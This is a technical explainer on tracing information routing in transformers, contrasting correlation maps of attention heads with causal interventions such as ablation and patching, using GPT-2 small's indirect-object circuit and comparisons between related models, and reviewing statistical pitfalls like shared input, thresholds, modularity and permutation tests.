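# Tracing Information Routing in Neural Networks: Correlations Between Components Compared with Causal Interventions

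## How information moves through a network, and two ways to study it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, consists of many parts that run in a fixed order, each working on numbers that earlier parts produced. The network's routing is the pattern of which parts pass information to which others as it turns a text into a prediction. Researchers trace routing in two main ways. They record the activity of the parts while the network runs and look for parts that are active together, or they change one part and measure the effects later in the network.

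### One prompt through a transformer

A competent language model should continue the prompt "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a bag to" with "Mary". This example uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but interpretability researchers still use it because they know its internals well. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up a vector for each token (its embedding, a list of 768 numbers) and adds a second vector for the token's position.

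Each position in the text has its own running vector. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets all layers communicate. At any depth, the vector at a position is the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added there. A component is a part that researchers treat as one unit, usually an attention head or an MLP block, and its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

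GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. The heads move information between positions. At the final "to", a head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including that one. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to one, converts the match scores into attention weights. Write aᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives to position j, xⱼ for the stream vector at j, and V and O for two of the head's weight matrices. The head then adds

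Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼVO

to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this operation are separable. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from, while V and O settle what moves and in what form. A head that puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" therefore adds, at "to", mostly a transformed copy of the stream at "Mary".

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the same position. What it computes at "John" stays at "John" until a later head moves it to another position.

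After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by the unembedding matrix to get a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can split the logits into one contribution from each head, one from each MLP block and one from the original embedding. The split covers only direct contributions, so it leaves out any effect a head has by passing information to another head.

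### Three questions about routing

A pathway is a particular sequence of components through which information reaches the output. For a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLP blocks, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues write out all four pathways: straight from embedding to output, through the first head only, through the second head only, and through both in turn. The same expansion for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, again without MLP blocks, has 13¹² terms, about 23 trillion, because each layer offers 12 heads and the option of bypassing them. Most of these presumably matter little for any one prediction. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) treats the model as a graph, with token representations as nodes and operations as edges. Its method works backwards from the prediction and keeps only edges whose contribution exceeds a threshold.

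The statement that information passes from head A to head B can mean that B could pick up what A writes, given the weights of both, that A and B are active on the same inputs, or that changing A's output would change B's output or the final prediction. Neuroscientists distinguish these as structural, functional and effective connectivity, a division that *Best of both worlds* sets out for research on brain stimulation. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence, whatever its cause, and effective connectivity as the influence one neural system exerts over another.

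In a transformer, the question about weights needs no input text at all. A can reach B to the extent that the directions A writes to in the stream overlap with the directions B reads from. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures the overlap with a coupling coefficient,

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where W is the writer's output matrix, R is the reader's input matrix and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. If the two matrices have a random orientation to each other, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream, so 1/768 in GPT-2 small. An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries, keys or values, which gives 28,512 head-to-head channels in that model. Wang's procedure selects 1,051 of them as exceptionally strong. These are potential channels, as Wang makes clear, and a strong one may carry nothing on a given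 input.

Such channels appear to predict only weakly which heads are active together. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a map of head weights with a map of correlated head activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, the two quantities correlated at only 0.075 across pairs of heads.

Joint activity is weak evidence of influence. The heads in a layer run in parallel on the same stream, so they cannot affect one another within a single pass through the model. Yet Li and colleagues found strong correlations between heads in the same layer, both in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, which has nearly the same architecture but different training. They attribute this to the heads' shared input.

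Observation can show which components are active together, but finding out whether a component affects the output requires an intervention. A researcher can ablate the component by removing its output or replacing it with a fixed or average value, or patch it by replacing its activation with the one it had in another run. If the logit for "Mary" then falls relative to the logit for "John", the component affected the output on that prompt, compared with the replacement used.

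Patching results depend on the prompts used for comparison. Ferrando and Voita found several heads that contributed to almost every prediction on prompts like the one about Mary and John, and contributed just as regularly on control prompts with three different names, so a patching experiment that draws its replacements from the control prompts misses them. Such an experiment finds components specific to the task, whereas Ferrando and Voita's method also finds those the model needs for any prediction. Interventions are also slower, because each one requires a new run of the model. Ferrando and Voita report that an automated patching search took eight minutes on this task, while their own method, which uses one recorded run, took five seconds.

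### Models that share parts

Researchers often want to know how a pathway changed when a model was trained further or made smaller. Such a comparison needs a rule for matching components in one model to components in the other, and two independently trained models don't come with one. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains, permuting the heads together with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. Twelve heads can be ordered in 479 million ways, so head 6 of layer 9 in one model has no particular reason to resemble head 6 of layer 9 in another model trained independently.

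The coordinates of the stream are also arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, from work on small transformers, that models with the same architecture but different seeds (random starting weights) compute the same function up to such a rotation. If two models share input and output weights, the directions determined by those weights stay fixed, but if they share none, every direction rotates.

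Researchers who compare independent models have to match heads by similarity instead. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures. They matched each head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention weights on a fixed set of prompts. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity of these best matches was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, so even the best match may be rather poor in the middle of the network. The procedure is also somewhat circular, because choosing pairs for their similarity raises any later measure of how similar they are.

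When two models share parts, the problem of matching their components largely disappears, because their common origin determines which components correspond before any measurement. The simplest case is fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on new data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, was fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. All its weights may have changed, but each of its heads still corresponds to one known head in the base model.

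Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the base weights frozen and trains a small adapter on top of them. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a pretrained matrix W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the small dimension they have in common and α sets the size of the update. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers beside 16.8 million frozen ones. B normally starts at zero, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes, so the adapted model begins as an exact functional copy of its base. Any difference in routing that appears later must come from BA.

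A smaller student model can also inherit layers from its teacher. DistilGPT-2 has six layers, which its developers initialised from every other layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 before training the student partly on the teacher's output probabilities. Layer numbers therefore differ between the two models, but knowing where the student's layers came from still helps match their components. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied a task in which the model must name a year later than a given one. Head 1 in layer 4 of the student closely reproduced the attention of head 1 in layer 9 of the teacher, with a mean correlation of 0.945. The two heads have the same number and the same proportional depth, as one would expect if the student's head began as a copy.

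Checkpoints are snapshots that developers save during a training run, and any two from the same run share all their training up to the earlier one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked attention heads through all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-14M for nine seeds. A head keeps its number throughout a run, though it may not have a role at the start. In the Pythia runs that Wang examined, the weight couplings between heads were at chance level at initialisation, and strong ones appeared within the first thousand steps. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* extends its account to checkpoints, which would mean that the stream's coordinates drift during training even though the heads keep their numbers.

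Heads within a single model can also share weights. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads with separate query matrices but only eight sets of key and value matrices, so every set serves four heads. Li and colleagues found that the weight pathways into the keys of heads in one such group were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.997), which they note the design guarantees. Similarity between these heads is therefore partly due to the architecture, and a comparison has to account for that before attributing any similarity to learning.

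In all five cases descent says which component is which. It does not say that the component still does the same job.

### The indirect-object task

To test whether a pathway has changed, researchers need one they already know. The most useful one comes from the prompt about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call the task indirect object identification. Two names appear, one appears again as the giver, and the model should predict the other. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, it averaged 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

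A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used patching to trace the model's version of this procedure backwards from the logits. They found a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. This circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Labels such as 9.6 mean layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

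| Class of heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | leaves a record at "went" of the name just before it |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal, by way of the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | final "to" | second "John" | alters the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" |
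| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | final "to" | "Mary" | copies the name into the prediction |
| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover (eight heads) | final "to" | varies by head | copies the name when ablation has silenced the name movers |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John". In one pathway through the table, a duplicate-token head carries information from the first "John" to the second, and an S-inhibition head carries it on to "to", where it enters the queries of a name mover. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and its position in the text, and the position has the greater effect. "Mary" reaches the output in one step, through the name mover, but only because the first pathway has steered that head's attention.

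If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as this account holds, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence that repeated the right name did so, raising the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23%. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

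The 26-head circuit is still not the whole mechanism. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all the name movers together and the logit difference fell by only 5%. A targeted search then found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference, so the 26 heads don't include everything the model uses for the task. The main experiments also left the MLP blocks intact, although removing all the MLP blocks after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

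Scores on the task vary considerably between studies, even for the same model. The score given above for GPT-2 small is 99.3%, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka report 94.8% and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. A difference in score between related models is therefore informative only if both were tested on the same prompts with the same scoring rule.

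## How correlations between components are computed

A correlation map is a table with one row and one column for every component of a model. Each entry is the correlation between the activations of two components over the same texts. The map for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small has 10,296 distinct entries, and the map for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776. Li and colleagues needed about half an hour on one graphics processor to make the map for GPT-2 small, including the statistical tests. The result depends on what a researcher records, how they summarise it and what they compare it with, and most of these choices discard information.

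### Recording the activations

The first step is to run the models on a fixed corpus. Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on 100,000 tokens drawn from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The corpus should be the same for each model because a correlation depends on the text as well as the weights. Suppose two heads respond to the same text feature X, and each adds independent noise of variance 1. Their correlation is v/(v + 1), where v is the variance of X over the corpus. This is 0.5 if v = 1 and 0.8 if v = 4, so the same weights give a higher correlation on a corpus where X varies more.

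The next choice is what to treat as a component. Li and colleagues used attention heads and list the omission of MLP blocks as a limitation. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, used the individual coordinates of one layer's hidden state, which they call neurons, and made a separate map for each text.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, correlated each coordinate of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B with the same coordinate one step later, after an attention or MLP operation. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. A running sum should produce something like this continuity, although they found it unexpected. If an operation adds an independent contribution whose variance is 56% of the coordinate's existing variance, the correlation between before and after is still 0.8. Correlating the stream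 with itself therefore mostly measures what it carries over unchanged. Component outputs, recorded before the model adds them to the stream, are better data on routing.

Some methods use importance scores instead of activations. For each prompt, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranks MLP neurons by how much of the model's top prediction it attributes to them, then counts how often two neurons both rank in the top k. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) notes that such counts are an unnormalised variant of correlation. They are misleading for neurons that rank highly on most prompts, because two such neurons will often appear together without having any specific relationship.

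### One number or a whole vector

At each token, a head in GPT-2 small outputs a vector of 768 numbers. Li and colleagues keep only the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each head then has one number per token, and the Pearson correlation between heads A and B is

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (bₜ − b̄)² ),

where aₜ and bₜ are the two lengths at token t, and ā and b̄ are their averages over all tokens. The value is 1 or −1 if the points lie exactly on a rising or falling line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. A strong relationship that isn't linear can also give 0.

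The length of a head's output measures how much the head writes to the stream, not what it writes. A name mover in the indirect-object circuit may write vectors of equal length for "Mary" and "John" that point in different directions. A name mover and a negative name mover may both write strongly at the same tokens, which would give their lengths a high positive correlation even though one head raises the logit of a name and the other lowers it.

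Canonical correlation keeps the vectors. It looks for one direction u in A's output and one direction v in B's output such that the projections onto them correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ = max over u and v of  uᵀΣ_AB v / √( uᵀΣ_AA u · vᵀΣ_BB v ).

Here Σ_AA and Σ_BB are the covariance matrices of the two outputs, and Σ_AB contains the covariances between them. The canonical correlations do not change if either output is rotated or stretched, which is useful because the coordinates of the stream are arbitrary. But this also means that two heads can have a canonical correlation near 1 because of a pair of directions that account for a tiny part of what either head writes.

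Searching over directions also inflates the correlation. The output of a head in GPT-2 small varies in only 64 dimensions, the head's internal width. Even so, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated heads should be about 0.49 over 1,000 independent samples. With 128 samples or fewer, it is always exactly 1, because the search can then fit any data perfectly. Correlating lengths takes far less data, which is probably one reason to use them.

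### Which positions to compare

Li and colleagues pool the tokens of all their texts, so each data point compares two heads at the same token. But many pathways carry information from one position to another. In the prompt about Mary and John, a duplicate-token head at the second "John" supplies information to an S-inhibition head at the final "to". If each head were active only at its own position, their correlation over the prompt's 13 words and punctuation marks would be −0.08, despite this connection.

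A researcher could instead average each head's activity over a prompt and correlate the averages across prompts. The two heads would then correlate, since both are active on prompts with a repeated name. But averaging hides movement between positions, so a transfer from "John" to "to" would look the same as two heads acting at one word. Fernando and Guitchounts used only the last token of each of 1,000 texts, which gives one data point per text and leaves out whatever happened at earlier positions, such as detecting the repeated name.

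In *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*, Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on three-digit addition and treated every coordinate at every position as a separate variable. Their correlation map has a block for each pair of positions. If the model moves information about one token to another position, an off-diagonal block should show high correlations, and they sometimes saw such blocks. The approach works because every addition problem has the same format, so a given position always has the same role, which is not true of ordinary text. Two positions that both copied from a third would also produce a block with high correlations, even if no information moved between them.

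### Correlation and influence

Correlation and influence between two components can each occur without the other. Neuroscientists distinguish them as functional connectivity (statistical dependence) and effective connectivity (influence). Karl Friston set out this distinction in a 2011 review that Li and colleagues cite, and *Application of Graph Theory for Identifying Connectivity Patterns in Human Brain Networks* uses it to classify the field's methods. Friston and colleagues stress that effective connectivity always has a direction and rests on an explicit causal model. According to Reid, Headley and colleagues, only some methods for analysing brain recordings are designed to infer causal interactions.

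Brain researchers usually have to estimate influence by fitting a causal model to indirect recordings. In a transformer, researchers have access to every activation and equation, and can change a component and run the model again. A correlation map doesn't use the equations or such interventions. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't reflect the fact that information can only flow from earlier layers to later ones.

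Two small examples show how far correlation and influence can diverge. Let X be a feature of the stream, and let X and all noise terms e be independent with variance 1. In the first example, components A and B both read X:

A = X + e₁
B = X + e₂

A and B each have variance 2, and their covariance is the variance of X, which is 1. Their correlation is therefore 1/2. Ablating A does not change B, because A does not appear in B's equation.

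Partial correlation is the correlation left after removing the part of each component that a third quantity predicts. To compute it, a researcher regresses A on X and B on X, then correlates what remains. With one third quantity, this is equivalent to

r_AB·X = (r_AB − r_AX · r_BX) / √( (1 − r_AX²)(1 − r_BX²) ).

In the example, r_AX and r_BX are both 0.71, so the numerator is 0.5 − 0.5 and the partial correlation is 0. The same result follows from the equations, since removing X leaves only e₁ and e₂.

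In the second example, B also reads A and partly counteracts it:

A = X + e₁
B = X − 0.5A + e₂

Substituting for A gives B = 0.5X − 0.5e₁ + e₂. X contributes 0.5 to the covariance of A and B, and e₁ contributes −0.5, so their correlation is 0. Yet raising A by 1 lowers B by 0.5, and ablating A increases the variance of B from 1.5 to 2. Anyone looking for related components in a correlation map would miss this pair. The partial correlation given X is −0.45, so here controlling for X reveals A's influence on B. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation may be fairly common in language models. For instance, the negative name movers work against the name movers.

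In a chain, the influence is real but indirect. Let A affect M, and M affect B:

A = e₁
M = A + e₂
B = M + e₃

The correlations are 0.71 between A and M, 0.82 between M and B, and 0.58 between A and B. On the map, A and B look directly connected, but ablating A changes B only through M, and the partial correlation between A and B given M is 0. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* describes the general pattern as a "filling in", in which a sparse set of influences produces a much denser set of correlations.

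When two models are compared, a change in one entry of the correlation map doesn't show which connection changed. Suppose training doubles the effect of A on M in the chain, so that M = 2A + e₂. The three correlations rise to 0.89, 0.91 and 0.82. The correlation between M and B increases even though the equation for B is the same as before. *Spectral dynamic causal modeling* gives a simulated example with three brain regions in which all three correlations also depend on the strength of a single connection.

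### The shared input of the residual stream

The first example above is typical of transformers, because all the heads in a layer read the same stream. Li and colleagues consider this shared input the dominant artefact in their setting and write that it inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude. Strong shared input makes a high correlation unavoidable. If two heads each correlate at 0.9 with a third quantity, their correlation with each other is at least 0.62.

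Li and colleagues control for the length of the stream vector by regressing it out of every head's activity and then correlating the residuals. This resembles global-signal regression in brain imaging, which removes the average signal of the whole brain. They use the resulting partial correlation as their main measure and report the plain correlation beside it.

Regressing out the length of the residual stream vector is a rather weak correction. In GPT-2 small, the length is a single number summarizing a vector with 768 coordinates. If two heads respond to the same direction in the stream, such as one that marks a repeated name, they will still correlate after the regression unless that direction happens to affect the length. Each layer in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models also rescales the stream to a standard size before passing it to the heads, so the heads receive almost no information about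 its length. Regressing out the length can help only to the extent that it correlates with something the heads do receive, such as how common a token is.

Regressing out an imperfect stand-in for the shared input removes only part of the false correlation. Suppose the researcher in the first example cannot measure X, only Z = X + e₃, where e₃ is also noise with variance 1. Regressing out Z lowers the correlation between A and B from 0.5 to 0.33, but the correct value is 0. In the maps by Li and colleagues, the strong bands of correlation within layers remain after the correction.

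The depth at which the stream is measured also matters. Li and colleagues write the stream vector as R⁽⁰⁾, presumably the stream at layer 0, before any head has added to it. A length measured there leaves out everything the layers go on to write, which is a large part of what later heads have in common. But regressing out a length measured at a later layer may remove the influence under study, just as controlling for M did in the chain. If head A is in layer 3 and head B is in layer 8, for example, the stream that B reads contains A's output.

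Controlling for a stream measured after both heads is worse still, because that stream contains the outputs of both. Suppose A, B and e are independent with variance 1, and C = A + B + e. The correlation between A and B is 0, but their partial correlation given C is −0.5, because for a given value of C, a high A makes a low B more likely. *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity* calls this Berkson's paradox and warns that partial correlation can therefore create a spurious connection that plain correlation would not.

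A more ambitious correction controls for all the other components at once. With Ω for the inverse of the covariance matrix of all components, the partial correlation of A and B given the rest is

−Ω_AB / √( Ω_AA · Ω_BB ).

Partial correlation removes indirect links through any component on the map, but not the effects of common causes missing from the map, such as the MLP blocks in a map of heads. *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling and Partial Correlation* shows that the network's structure makes the partial correlation between two components zero when neither affects the other and they do not jointly influence a third. The second condition rarely holds in a transformer, where a late head may read the outputs of dozens of earlier ones, so many pairs would have a non-zero partial correlation without any connection between them.

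The full correction also needs more data. The inverse exists only if there are more samples than components. The maps by Zheng and colleagues for Pythia-160M cover 768 coordinates and use texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens, so the inverse can't be computed for the shorter texts without further assumptions. Masuda and colleagues' formulas for sampling error imply that, with 1,024 independent tokens, the full partial correlation would have twice the error of the Pearson correlation. Brain imaging studies also report that partial correlation is much less reliable than plain correlation. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* proposes addressing this with regularisation, which penalises large or numerous connections when fitting them.

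### Thresholds and communities

A map with thousands of correlations is hard to read, so researchers often discard the weaker ones. Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the connections. Some researchers also drop the strengths of the remaining correlations and record only whether each pair of components is connected. Masuda and colleagues advise against this, partly because there is no agreed way to choose the threshold and the results are often sensitive to it.

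A threshold does not reliably separate direct from indirect links. Masuda and colleagues give an example in which two direct links, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, create an indirect link with a correlation of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 correctly keeps the direct links and removes the indirect one. But if the direct links have correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 and the indirect one 0.2, the same threshold removes all three.

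Choosing a threshold is harder when comparing two models. If both use the same threshold, the model with stronger correlations overall keeps more links, and many network measures depend heavily on the number of links. Keeping the same share of links in both models avoids this problem but includes weaker, less reliable links in the model with lower correlations. *Cross-validation of correlation networks using modular structure* (2023) proposes choosing the threshold by how well the resulting groups hold up on held-out data.

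Li and colleagues keep every positive correlation between two heads, however small, as a weight W and set negative correlations to 0. They discard the negative correlations because their grouping algorithm cannot handle negative weights and because the regression on stream length may create artificial negative correlations. As a result, a head that is inactive whenever another is active counts as unrelated to it. Masuda and colleagues point out that negative correlations can help identify groups, since they should mostly occur between members of different groups.

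A community is a set of components more strongly correlated with each other than with the rest. The usual way to find communities is to look for the grouping with the highest modularity,

Q = (1/2m) · Σᵢⱼ ( Wᵢⱼ − γ · kᵢkⱼ/2m ) · δ(cᵢ, cⱼ).

Here kᵢ is the sum of the weights on component i's connections, and 2m is the sum of kᵢ over all components. The term δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if i and j are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The fraction kᵢkⱼ/2m is the weight expected between i and j if connections were random but each component kept its total weight. When γ = 1, Q is therefore the share of weight inside communities minus the share expected by chance. In that case, four heads that form two separate pairs give Q = 0.5 when grouped by pair and 0 when all four are grouped together.

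Higher values of the resolution γ favour smaller communities. Li and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every head in its own group and merges groups as long as Q increases. They tried 16 values of γ from 0.5 to 2 and kept the grouping with the highest Q. If they computed each grouping's Q with the γ that produced it, the lowest γ would always give the highest Q, because raising γ lowers Q for every possible grouping. At γ = 0.5, a single community of all heads already has Q = 0.5. They report only 0.176 for GPT-2 small, so they probably used γ = 1 to compare all the groupings.

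The expected weight in the formula is a questionable baseline for correlations. It assumes that weights can vary independently, but two components that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. Masuda and colleagues report that even independent random data produce a network with many closed triangles when the correlations are turned into yes-or-no links. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) describes an alternative for correlation matrices that can account for the single strongest factor behind all the signals. In a map of attention heads, much of that factor would presumably be the shared stream. A method that doesn't account for it may return communities that largely reproduce the layers.

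### Null models

Some high correlations and some communities will appear in any map, so a finding needs a null model: a version of the data or the network that lacks the structure in question. The researcher runs the same analysis on B such versions and counts how many give a result at least as large as the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large) / (B + 1).

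The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 versions. Li and colleagues used 10,000, which allows values down to 0.0001. Running many tests also produces false positives. If no two heads in GPT-2 small were related, testing all 10,296 pairs at the 0.05 level would still produce about 515 apparent relationships. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this using BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some internal activations correlated with the reviewers' sentiment at the 0.05 level, though according to the paper's analysis, none would be expected to survive a correction for the number of tests.

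Phase shuffling tests whether two heads are related at all. It treats a head's activity across tokens as a sum of waves of different frequencies and shifts each wave by a random amount, separately for every head, without changing the wave's strength. Each head's activity stays as smooth or as jumpy as before, but any alignment between heads is lost. Randomly reordering the tokens would be too easy a test, because activity often changes gradually and two smooth series can line up by chance far more than two jumpy ones. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, similarly rejected plain shuffling because every smooth quantity it examined passed easily. But in a transformer, phase shuffling also destroys the alignment that comes from shared input, so two heads can be far more correlated than their shuffled versions just because both read the same stream.

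Label permutation tests whether communities match a classification from another source. Li and colleagues compared their communities with the seven classes of heads in the indirect-object circuit. They kept the communities fixed and shuffled the class labels among the 26 heads. One of their measures was purity, the share of heads that fall in the most common community for their class. Shuffled labels gave an average purity of about 0.66, so the 0.81 they obtained for the partial-correlation map is only about 0.15 above chance, though still significant.

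Shuffling labels across the whole circuit ignores depth. The name movers are all in layers 9 and 10 and the S-inhibition heads are all in layers 7 and 8, so communities that only followed the layers could also beat this baseline. Shuffling labels within each layer would rule that out. Li and colleagues shuffled within layers in their test on Llama-3.1-8B, where the labels were the groups of heads that share key and value matrices.

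To test whether the structure comes from training, Li and colleagues ran the same analysis on an untrained GPT-2 small with random weights, using the same corpus. Its modularity was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the trained model. The untrained model has the same architecture, including a residual stream that all heads in a layer share, so it controls for some of the shared input, but not for shared input that training creates, such as a learned direction that many heads read.

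Randomising everything also does not separate what the token embeddings contribute from what the layers do with them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates the two in an experiment that predicts the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. Compared only with guessing, all of this explained variance would have seemed to come from the layers. *PhysSAE* adds a baseline of networks with the same architecture trained on other equations. For language models, the equivalent baseline would be models trained on other data, which could show whether a community is specific to one model or appears after almost any training.

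## Comparing two models that share parts: overall pattern and single pathways

A researcher who compares two correlation maps usually wants to know how well they agree overall and which connections differ. Two maps of GPT-2 small can be almost perfectly correlated even when dozens of connections between heads differ.

### Lining up the maps

Both maps must list the same components in the same order. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, this only requires keeping each head's number. If the models have different numbers of layers, the result depends largely on which layers are paired. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the attention patterns of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.631 when they paired layers with the same number, but 0.894 when they paired layers at the same proportional depth.

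Both models should also split the text into the same tokens. Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have different tokenizers, so either the text or the tokens must have differed. A base model and its fine-tuned versions normally share a tokenizer, which avoids the problem.

The correlation between heads i and j is xᵢⱼ in one model and yᵢⱼ in the other. The agreement between the maps, r, is the Pearson correlation between these two sets of values, calculated across pairs of heads instead of tokens, with each pair counted once. *Identification and Query of Activated Gene Pathways in Disease Progression* (2009) uses the same measure to test whether genes that are closely associated in a control group are also closely associated in tuberculosis patients. If fine-tuning halved every correlation, r would still be 1, so a researcher should also report the average and spread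 of each map.

Communities need a different measure, because their numbering is arbitrary. For groupings C and D of the same heads, the normalised mutual information is

NMI = 2·I(C; D) / (H(C) + H(D)).

H is the entropy of a grouping, which is higher when the heads are spread over more communities or more evenly among them. I measures how much knowing a head's community in one model helps predict its community in the other. NMI is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for groupings that share no information, but unrelated groupings usually score above 0 by chance. When Li and colleagues shuffled the circuit classes among 26 heads, the average NMI between the classes and the heads' communities was still about 0.17. The Louvain algorithm can also return different communities for the same map if it processes the heads in a different order, so comparing two runs on one model gives a useful baseline.

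A head's total connection strength, which the modularity formula also uses, is the sum of 143 entries in GPT-2 small, so random errors partly cancel. But real changes can cancel too, since a head that loses 0.4 with one partner and gains 0.4 with another keeps the same total.

### Testing the whole map

The Mantel test is the standard test of whether two such maps are related. It dates from a 1967 study of whether cancer cases cluster in space and time. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) describes how the researcher multiplies the corresponding entries of the two maps and adds the products. The researcher then shuffles the labels of one map, so that whole rows and columns move together, and computes the sum again. Repeating the shuffle many times produces the null distribution for the p-value.

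Guillot and Rousset show that this test fails when both maps depend on location. They simulated two unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across 50 sites. At the 5% level, the test should have found a relationship in 5% of the data sets. With the strongest spatial structure, it did so in 25% to 40% of them, and in up to 55% when there were 200 sites. Shuffling removed the spatial structure as well as any relationship between the variables, so the test compared the real data with data that were unrealistically disordered. Most of the error remained when they controlled for the distance between sites.

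In a transformer, depth has the same effect as location. Suppose the correlations between heads in each of two models average 0.5 within layers and 0.1 between layers, with an overall standard deviation of 0.2. One pair of heads in 13 lies within a layer, so this difference alone gives the two models' maps a correlation of 0.28, even if no head in one model resembles any particular head in the other. A permutation test that shuffles all 144 heads freely would make 0.28 look highly significant.

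Shuffling heads only within their own layer solves this. Every shuffled map then keeps the average of each layer-by-layer block and also gives about 0.28, so only a resemblance between particular heads can raise the result above the baseline. This shuffle is also correct in principle for independently trained models, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shuffle should move each group of four heads that share key and value matrices as a unit, and reorder the heads within each group.

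The test is too easy to pass when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Their heads correspond from the start, so even a heavily altered map would probably give a tiny p-value. The size of r, compared with suitable baselines, is much more informative.

### Testing a single entry

To test whether one correlation changed, researchers often use Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ).

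With N independent samples, z has a variance of about 1/(N − 3), whatever the true correlation. For two correlations from separate samples of equal size, the test statistic is

Z = (z₁ − z₂) / √( 2/(N − 3) ),

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 tokens, a change from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a Z of 3.0.

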